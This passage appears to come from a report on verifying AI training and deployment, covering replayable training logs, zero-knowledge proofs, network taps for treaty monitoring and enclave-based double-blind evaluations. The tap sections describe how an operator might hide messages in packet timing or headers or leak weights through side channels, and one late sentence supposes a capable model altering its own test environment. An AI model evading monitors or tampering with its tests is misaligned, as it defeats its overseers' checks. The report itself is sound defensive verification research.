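When the correct sum of a set of large and small terms is 0.002, an Nvidia A100 gives 0.0020, but an Nvidia L40S gives 0 because it loses the small terms when it rounds their sum with the large ones. Differences like this build up over a training run until two honestly conducted runs have visibly different weights. Comparing hashes of the weights is then useless, because a single changed bit produces an unrelated hash.

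#### Tolerating the difference

Su and colleagues keep a tolerance but compare gradients instead of weights. Gradients are the calculated directions in which the weights should change. They first measure how far honest re-runs differ across ten kinds of GPU and set a limit for each percentile of the differences. The developer commits to its log, and a committee then re-runs randomly chosen segments. In the re-run segments, this check caught every shortcut they tried, such as skipping part of each batch or calculating with less precision than declared. It also blocked all the targeted manipulations that had got past proof-of-learning.

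Checking logs this way takes little extra computing or storage. When a committee of five re-ran 5% of the segments, total computing rose by 14.3%. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps cut storage for a million steps from 91 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. These figures come from fine-tuning 25 million of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model, a much smaller job than training a large model from scratch.

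The cost is low only because the committee re-runs a small sample. A million steps make 500 segments, of which it re-runs 25. If 1% of the segments are false, the sampling formula gives the committee only about a 22% chance of finding one. To compensate, Su and colleagues have the developer pay a deposit, about $493 in their example, which it loses if a segment fails the check. That may well keep a cloud company honest towards a customer. I would not expect it to deter a state, and Su and colleagues assume that everyone involved is economically rational.

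A tolerance can also reject honest developers' work, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of segments checked. In most of the reported tests, the tolerance rejected no more than 0.1% of honest segments, but it rejected 1.1% in the worst case, when it was reused on a different dataset. Over 300 segments, a 0.1% rate gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 1.1% rate gives a 96% chance. The verifier would therefore have to investigate individual failures before accusing anyone.

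#### Making the re-run exact

This problem disappears if the re-run matches the original bit for bit. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each operation, and logs the direction of rounding wherever another GPU might round the other way. An auditor who repeats the procedure using the logged directions gets identical weights. The method worked across three types of GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for the language model was about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries.

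Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix units add and round, and wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced, bit for bit, the results of multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on three generations of chips. The developer changes nothing and only has to tell the verifier which GPU it used. But ordinary processors are much slower at this work, so the method suits small samples. A complete replay would also have to reproduce the other operations and the exchange of results between GPUs.

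Developers can instead fix the order of addition from the start. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), doing so in the programs that run language models reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. The same paper describes the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to train its V4 model as deterministic from end to end. A deterministic system gives the same result each time on the same kind of machine, which may be enough for a verifier with matching GPUs.

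Getting bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of hardware takes more computation. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that forces one order of operations on all hardware. Gensyn, the company behind it, has used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Gensyn published the model's data and code, a hash for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a program that lets anyone replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip.

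Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training with RepOps takes about five times as long as optimised training, not counting the hashing. On the 48 H100s they used, standard software processed 1,136,000 tokens a second, RepOps 217,000, and RepOps with a hash at every step 169,000. The published run was therefore about 6.7 times slower than standard software, taking 27.8 days of computing instead of about four. The researchers expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by calculating the hashes on the GPU. The remaining slowdown is harder to avoid, and few commercial developers would accept it for their largest models unless forced to.

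Replaying a single step is feasible on one GPU. At the cluster's speed per GPU, an H100 would need about 17 minutes to replay the first step after a checkpoint. The last step before the next checkpoint would take about 29 hours, because the GPU must first replay the 99 steps before it. The whole run has around 86,000 steps, and Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together replay all of them. RepOps is proprietary, so volunteers who use the supplied program still depend to some extent on the developer's software.

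### Proofs without re-running

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets the verifier check that a calculation gave the stated result, without re-running it or learning the secret inputs. The developer does nearly all the work of producing the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is particularly hard to prove this way because it runs for a long time, involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the last.

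The early results were for small networks. *zkDL* (2023) reported a proving time of less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system designed to combine the proofs of many steps into one, took far longer on an image network of the same size. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its time as about 15 minutes per step, while Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes. Using their rounding log, Srivastava and colleagues needed six seconds per step to train and audit a comparable network.

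Two later papers, *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), reduce the amount to prove by covering only LoRA, in which most of the weights stay fixed. In the second paper's system, proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on how many weights were added. A laptop could check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take 47 hours to prove and cover about 20 million tokens. Open-1B's training covered roughly 20,000 times as many tokens and changed all the weights.

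Liang and colleagues consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models. In their alternative, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the checkpoint's score on them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training lasted. This could help an auditor confirm a claim about what a model can do. It provides no evidence about which data or how much computing went into the model, so it can't replace a training log.

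*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and weights but not the training method, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. For many developers, the method is also a trade secret.

### Runs that nobody logged

According to Scher and Thiergart, a verifier that has replayed enough of a log to trust it can check practically any property of that training run, including the data, the model's architecture and the training settings. The verifier can also determine the computing used and the order of the steps from the log. But it can't learn whether the developer trained another model on other machines. Shavit similarly notes that hashed transcripts published voluntarily by developers would not rule out an undisclosed run.

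A log therefore has to be part of a wider account of the hardware, such as Shavit's chip snapshots or the capacity totals described earlier. Re-running the declared work also shows how much time and energy it needs, which helps tighten the bound that power readings place on hidden computing.

Such a log would provide the independent check on developers' figures that Ansari found lacking in the EU, the United States and the UK. The developer Gensyn publishes a log that outsiders can replay exactly. It has a business reason to, since it wants to sell computing on a network of machines whose owners don't trust each other. Some other open projects publish part of such a record. EleutherAI, for example, released checkpoints of its Pythia models with the exact order of the training data, which let Choi and colleagues run their memorisation test on them.

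### Who sees the data

Gensyn could publish everything because it had nothing it needed to keep secret. A commercial developer would have to show the verifier its weights, data and code, which are the things it most wants to protect. Choi and colleagues assume the verifier can keep secrets, and Su and colleagues offer no privacy during an audit.

Shavit proposes re-running part of the training on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The developer would hand over only hashes in advance and bring the matching data and weights to the cluster when an audit requires them. The re-running could also happen in a secure enclave. Either way, the verifier needs hardware that can run a segment of the original training, and for the largest models even a short segment may take thousands of GPUs.

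To reduce that burden, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run the chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and the two repeat the process until the remaining segment is small enough for the verifier to run. Nobody has yet tried this on a large model.

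## Recording network traffic outside the chips

A network tap is a device that copies all the traffic on a cable, while a training log contains only what the developer chose to write down. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes a complete verification system built around such taps. It deals with the hardest case, in which the operator and the verifier are rival states that each work with their own companies and have some of the world's best hackers.

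Cankaya wants to check how a data centre uses models as well as whether it trains them. A treaty might require approval for every model before anyone uses it, or ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. The total number of operations or amount of energy used reveals little about compliance with either rule. The hardest violation to catch would be using an approved model for a banned purpose. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training.

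### From a chatbot's answer to a hash

The operator divides its servers into units, perhaps pods of a few hundred AI chips, whose only connections to the outside are cables with taps on them. By default, the taps do not record traffic between servers inside a unit. When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the system creates a record as follows:

1. The question enters the unit through a tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with logins, file transfers and everything else on the cable.
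2. The tap hashes this stream in batches, without working out where one file ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre, and a splitter sends an identical copy to the operator. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic supposedly contained.

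The hashes prevent the operator from editing the data afterward. The operator can still lie in the manifest, but any lie has to be consistent with the data.

Cankaya keeps the taps simple so that an attacker has little to exploit. The taps' circuits would do one fixed job that nobody can reprogram, and they would never interpret the traffic's content.

A dishonest operator might hide a message in details that the hashes do not cover, such as the timing of packets or the arbitrary numbers in their headers. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore forwards each packet at a new time and overwrites those numbers with random ones. Whoever picked the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so the operator and verifier generate them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

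### Checking samples on the operator's premises

At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to an auditing room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.

Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the customer's request and re-runs the declared model on it. It also screens the result for banned uses, possibly with a language model. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters' results match. If there is no problem, Cankaya proposes releasing only the hashes of the checked data. Confidential data therefore never has to leave the site, even in encrypted form.

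The arrangement still exposes the operator's weights and customer data to the verifier's computers, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A corrupted cluster could leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, which would block the verdict. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The room could be as small as three server racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data centre.

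An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the audit. A different result from the re-run is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Inspectors would soon wreck an agreement if they treated every fault as cheating, but would weaken deterrence if they excused every mismatch as a malfunction. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure to the negotiators, and wants tests done first to establish which faults are typical.

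To make exact re-runs possible, the operator would record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it split the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes while a model is in service. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, but the program was a proof of concept not built for speed.

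Random sampling keeps checking manageable. Cankaya illustrates this with zero-knowledge proofs, which might one day replace the auditing room. Proving one request to a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 803 seconds on one GPU, so 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all passed, the verifier would be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

In the same example, however, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day, and 0.028% of that is about 4.8 million. The audit would expose an operator that secretly served an unapproved model to the public. It would probably miss a banned use that took only a few thousand requests, the kind of violation Cankaya considers hardest to catch.

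### What replaces a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's central claim is that the system needs no chip that both sides trust. Rival states would struggle to agree on one because a manufacturer can hide a backdoor without adding any circuits, by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could accept, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

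Each side still needs computers that it trusts. The verifier relies on its own taps, for example, and because the operator does not trust them, it monitors everything they send. The only parts both sides must accept contain no computing logic. The simplest fibre splitter is made of fused strands of glass, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

If the operator suspects that the verifier's tap hides signals in the wavelength or timing of its light, it can pass the light through its own relay, which turns the signal into electricity and back into light at a different time. A second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the tap, so the verifier can confirm that the relay left the hashes unchanged.

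Re-running a large model takes powerful GPUs, which are too complex to secure in this way. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer send the GPU the inputs but not the result the operator declared, then compare the GPU's result with the declared one. A corrupted GPU cannot copy the declared result because it never receives it.

In principle, the operator could keep its existing AI chips and the builders could use off-the-shelf parts, so Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months. Deutsche Börse already uses 60 similar devices to record and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt stock exchange. But nobody has built a device that uses fixed circuits to rewrite packet headers. The most advanced version that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch.

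The system also depends on a guarded site. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters and other simple parts. The verifier would therefore have to trust guards and wiring instead of a chip. This seems better for a few large sites, because states have long experience of guarding buildings. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the taps securely or how to power them.

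A state that wants to cheat in secret has to get past every safeguard on every attempt, since a single discovery would expose it, but it can practise on a replica first.

### Work that never crosses a tap

A unit can train or run a model internally without sending anything through its taps. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the unit, but does not aim to stop the work itself. If the operator used a secretly trained model to answer customers, re-running the declared model would give different answers from the ones customers received.

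The design's value therefore depends on how much information can still leak out. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second could leak through the tapped links. At that rate, copying out 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 250 years, and the weights of leading models are larger than that. But the same rate would leak about a megabyte a day, enough for the text of a long novel. Nobody has tested the estimate on real traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in judging whether taps on outside links are enough.

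Information can also bypass the cables as radio waves or sound, or through the power supply. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. Workers assemble and test today's high-security power filters mostly by hand, in small numbers, so protecting many data centres would require a design that can be mass-produced.

Taps on the links inside a data centre would record more of the work itself, but they would miss any traffic that doesn't cross those links. Google's pods, for example, can contain more than 9,000 AI chips. Cankaya notes that a leading model could be trained entirely inside one pod, without sending any traffic through taps on the links between pods.

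Nvidia's 72-GPU racks present a similar problem because their GPUs communicate over copper. A simple splitter can tap optical fibre but not copper. Tapping copper would require manufacturers' help, and production couldn't start for at least a year. Cankaya also expects the racks to grow.

A verifier can reduce the gap with a memory test like the one described earlier for idle GPUs, which also overwrites any hidden model. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. But it cannot reveal a data centre that the verifier does not know about.

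### The price of the taps

Taps on outside links are cheap because AI services send out little data compared with what their chips exchange internally. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 GPUs generates about 385,000 tokens a second. The packaging around each token brings it to about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out

$$385{,}000\times250\ \text{bytes}\approx96\ \text{megabytes per second}$$

An ordinary network card could handle that. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic and estimates that this would take 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each. Together they would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

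Internal taps would cost more. Cankaya estimates that taps on links to storage would add 0.3–0.5% to the data centre's cost, and taps on the optical links between AI chips would add 0.2–1.5%. At a site as expensive as Colossus 1, the taps between chips would cost between $19 million and $140 million.

The $885,000 covers only materials. Guards, inspectors, power filters and auditing rooms would probably cost far more, and the operator also bears the risk of breakdowns. A 256-GPU unit may earn $100,000 a day, so if a faulty tap cut off its only outside link, the lost revenue would soon exceed the price of the tap. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

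### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues include network taps among six layers of verification. Their taps record data passing between AI chips, whereas Cankaya's sit on outside links by default.

| Layer | Depends on | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips | Gives the most detail about what chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
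| Network taps | Separate devices | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Separate devices | Can work with existing chips | Verifiers must install many sensors and probably build trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | People | Simple and ready to introduce | Effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
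| Interviews with staff | People | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie without being found out |
| National intelligence | People | A state may be able to act alone | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They want several because each could fail for a different reason. For example, a backdoor in an AI chip might defeat the first layer but would not stop an engineer from reporting a secret project. Two layers that each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 9% if their failures were independent, but still 30% if the same flaws caused both to fail.

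Taps and power sensors may be less independent than they appear in the table, because both need a secure cluster for re-running work and guards to prevent hidden connections. Someone who corrupted the cluster or the guards could weaken both layers at once. The layers that depend on people avoid this problem and could be available soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably circumvent the other three layers until research has made substantial progress.

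*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) groups the options differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It describes the three approaches as complementary and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

### Prototypes

Oxford's 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would require major investment.

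The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot close to Cankaya's design. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the pilot as combining taps and re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200s, but gives no results or costs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports Amodo's assessment of the field's progress. The algorithms had advanced considerably, but the security of the servers for re-running work, the checks on tap installation, and physical security were all "not on track", and nobody had begun adversarial tests of re-execution.

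Published measurements are available for a simpler device, which limits how much data can pass between machines and ignores the content. Copies of a model have to exchange large updates during training, but can serve customers without communicating with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this difference on two machines with two A100 GPUs each:

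| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Training that rarely exchanges updates | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes per second |

An alarm set at one megabyte per second distinguished both kinds of training from both kinds of inference. Training with rare updates reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still triggered the alarm. Loading a model before inference also exceeded the limit, so a verifier would have to make an exception for it.

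Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple version would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no new equipment. It needs so little because it runs as software on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify the readings. The limit also cannot distinguish one model from another or prevent small training runs inside a group of connected chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference and might stay below the limit.

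Lucid Computing, a startup, plans to put a broader system through adversarial tests over 18 months. It will equip two servers with a total of 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's own team will choose the attacks, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The first version will record statistics about network traffic instead of the traffic itself. Lucid does not consider this version strong enough for a treaty, and says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 AI chips is an unsolved problem.

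## Testing a model inside a secure enclave

Counters, meters, logs and network taps measure how a developer uses its hardware. A verifier may also want to know how the finished model behaves, for example whether it helps users plan a cyberattack. To find out, an evaluator has to put test questions to the model, which has usually forced either the evaluator or the developer to expose a secret. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them and may later train on them, on purpose or by accident. If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator can copy them.

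On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which a Gemini Flash-Lite model answered questions that Google could not see, while the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Both the questions and the weights were inside a secure enclave, the kind of hardware-isolated environment that the section on activity counters described as a safe place for a meter.

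Two organisations ran tests: the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions. The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests.

Benchmark questions often leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Another study found that leaks inflate scores, and that they do so more for larger models. A developer could instead give an outside evaluator the model's weights so that the benchmark stays secret, but as far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever done this with a frontier model.

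### How an enclave works

On an ordinary cloud computer, the operator's software manages every customer's memory and can read it. The pilot's enclave was a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, which the processor shielded from the operator. When such an enclave starts, the processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops, and no software can read it in the meantime. The operator still manages the memory but finds only encrypted data there. It can also see when and where the enclave reads and writes, as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

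Encryption doesn't tell the evaluator what software is waiting inside the enclave, and that software might simply send the questions to Google. The evaluator therefore asks for an attestation before it uploads anything:

1. While the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the application. The resulting hashes are the enclave's measurements.
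2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys for encrypted communication and adds the public key to the attestation. Data that the evaluator encrypts with it can be read only inside that enclave.
3. The evaluator supplies a random number, which the attestation has to include. This prevents anyone from replaying an old one.
4. The chip signs all of this with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer fused into it.
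5. The evaluator checks the signature, then the certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for that chip's key. The chain of certificates ends at a key that belongs to the manufacturer.
6. The evaluator compares the measurements with the values it expects and uploads its questions only if they all match.

For the last step, the evaluator needs a trustworthy source for the expected values. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same program, anyone can compute the expected hash. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues explain, the evaluator learns that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which.

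The lowest layers, such as the code that controls the processor's internal operations, are closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same layers, which means the operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

AI models also need a GPU, which has its own memory outside the processor's control. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave mode. It has its own identity key and certificate chain, and it exchanges encrypted data with the processor.

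### From one customer to two

Enclaves were designed for a simpler problem, protecting one customer from a cloud company it distrusts. A double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes in both balances, outputs only the name of the richer person and deletes everything else. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then uploads their balance.

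This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. An AI developer's inference code contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may too. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, which cannot send data anywhere, and excludes anything that can reach the network. A program in the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only listed functions.

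The list addresses leaks but not correctness. A hidden series of additions and multiplications can't send the questions to Google, but the evaluator can't tell which calculation it performs.

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
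3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or a mock set of questions for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real code and data through encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party they have agreed on, and shuts down.

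### What the pilot tested

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research and policy news. It ran on a single H100 in one of Google's cloud data centres, next to a processor with Intel's enclave technology, TDX.

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They were designed to elicit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute used a private set of questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

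Neither evaluator published a score. According to MINT, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report doesn't give the number of questions, and it describes no attempt to break into the enclave. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations with real secrets can agree on such a test and complete it. It adds nothing to public knowledge of Gemini's safety and little to knowledge of how well enclaves withstand attacks.

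The evaluators were more independent of Google than the sources that describe the method. MINT reports that AVERI took no payment for the work and accepts no money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free model access from several, including Google DeepMind. But 15 of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google among OpenMined's early funders.

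### Three gaps that lead back to Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Gemini's inference code depends on Google's own software libraries, and rewriting it to use only public ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions did not cover all of it either, limits that AVERI knew about and accepted.

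The enclave's operating system was the second problem. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the same code and confirm that the measurements match.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who relies on such a service learns that Google considers the enclave genuine.

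All three gaps depend on Google, the company the questions had to stay hidden from. Each might be minor if it depended on a different company. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be more cautious to say that Google could not see them unless it misused software or services it controls.

That is still an improvement on the usual arrangement, in which the developer receives the questions in readable form and promises by contract not to store them. The developer can break that promise by accident, for instance if an engineer turns on logging and the logs later end up in a training set. With the enclave, a leak would probably have taken deliberate effort or a serious bug. The pilot therefore protected the questions well against accidents, but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

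### The rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using public stand-ins for the confidential material. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The enclave combined an H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent nearly all the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. The researchers could not yet hide the model's architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. The later method of blacking out code addresses this problem.

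The 2026 pilot confirmed that human work is the main constraint. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were the main burden, but they don't say how many hours these took. They put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia's 2023 account of the H100, not from a measurement in the pilot. If the figure is right, a test that normally takes 100 GPU-hours would take at most about 105.

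The human effort will matter more if such tests become routine. MINT describes an Illinois law that, from 2028, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. A procedure that takes weeks of negotiation for each pair of organisations would be hard to repeat for every new model. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an attestation will eventually be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

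### Attestable Audits

A test result is more useful to the public if they can tell that it came from the model they are using. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-stage protocol for this, with each stage run inside an enclave.

The first stage is optional and compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits into an enclave with little memory. The enclave hashes both versions and signs a statement that the small one came from the large one. In the second stage, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement

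$$A_{M,\,C,\,D\,\rightarrow\,R}$$

which ties the hashes of the model $M$, the test code $C$ and the dataset $D$ to the result $R$. The statement goes into a public log, while the model and the questions stay secret.

In the last stage, the developer loads a model to serve customers. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Customers receive each answer with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and its test result. The Google pilot had no equivalent of this stage.

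Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's enclaves, called Nitro, did not support GPUs, so a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had to run on an ordinary processor. The group put 500 questions from each of three public benchmarks to the model and measured the cost:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
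| No enclave, four cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, eight cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The work ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than without it, as the first two rows show, but cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. Most of the expense came from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that their audits cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure matches the ratio for four cores without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

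The costs are small in absolute terms. A test that processes 200,000 tokens would cost about $12 in the enclave and 24 cents on the GPU. Time is the greater obstacle, because the test would take 30 hours in the enclave and less than 17 minutes on the GPU.

An enclave with a GPU should remove most of this difference. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a finished version would cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Nvidia's much lower figure, less than 5% extra computing, describes the chip's performance rather than the price of a whole system. Nobody involved in the Google pilot has published a measurement showing which estimate is closer to what an auditor would pay.

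Compression also affected the results. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. On a safety test, it gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the original. If a developer served the full model but had only the compressed one tested, the published score would be for a slightly different product, even though the signed statement correctly records how the two are related.

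### Reusing the protocol

So far, each new combination of developer, auditor and secret material has needed its own protocol and a new chain of trust. *Cove* (2026) is a framework for building audits from reusable parts. Each part is a computation with its own attestation, and an audit can pass one part's output to the next.

The framework covers three uses. The simplest is to attach an attested test result to a deployed model. Another is a confidential benchmark like the one in the Google pilot. In the most complex, two parties verify each other's capabilities, which could suit rival developers or states. The prototype, whose code is public, runs a confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel's TDX. It addresses the work that has to be repeated for each audit, but people would still have to agree on what to test and review the test code.

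### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation that includes hashes of the inputs and outputs, as in Attestable Audits, proves which software ran which test on which model, and what the result was. This assumes that the chip works as intended and that its keys are still secret. Of the four links from the first section, an enclave mainly secures the read path, where a developer might otherwise alter the answers. It does little for interpretation or coverage.

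An attestation identifies the program that scored a model, but that program may score answers incorrectly. When Schnabl and colleagues tested the compressed Llama, their program could not read the format of some answers. Counting those answers as errors gave a score of 51.4%, and leaving them out gave 57.4%. An attestation would have been equally valid for either score.

Measurements can also be incomplete. If a setting affects what the software does but is missing from the hash, someone can change it without changing the attestation. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which the security firm Trail of Bits treated such settings as a major source of vulnerabilities.

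The standard measurements record the enclave's state when it starts. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a highly capable model tried to alter its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. That would require the software to keep checking itself. Gloria Z explains that a compromised operating system could modify programs after start-up and that a launch measurement would not reveal the change.

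It is also unclear whether the tested model is the one that customers use. AVERI received answers from whatever weights Google loaded, and the technical report describes no comparison with the weights that Google serves to the public. (A later section deals with substituted models.) The last stage of Attestable Audits would resolve this, but only if the developer ran its whole service in enclaves. That is becoming more plausible, since Apple, WhatsApp and Google have already built AI services around enclaves to assure customers of their privacy.

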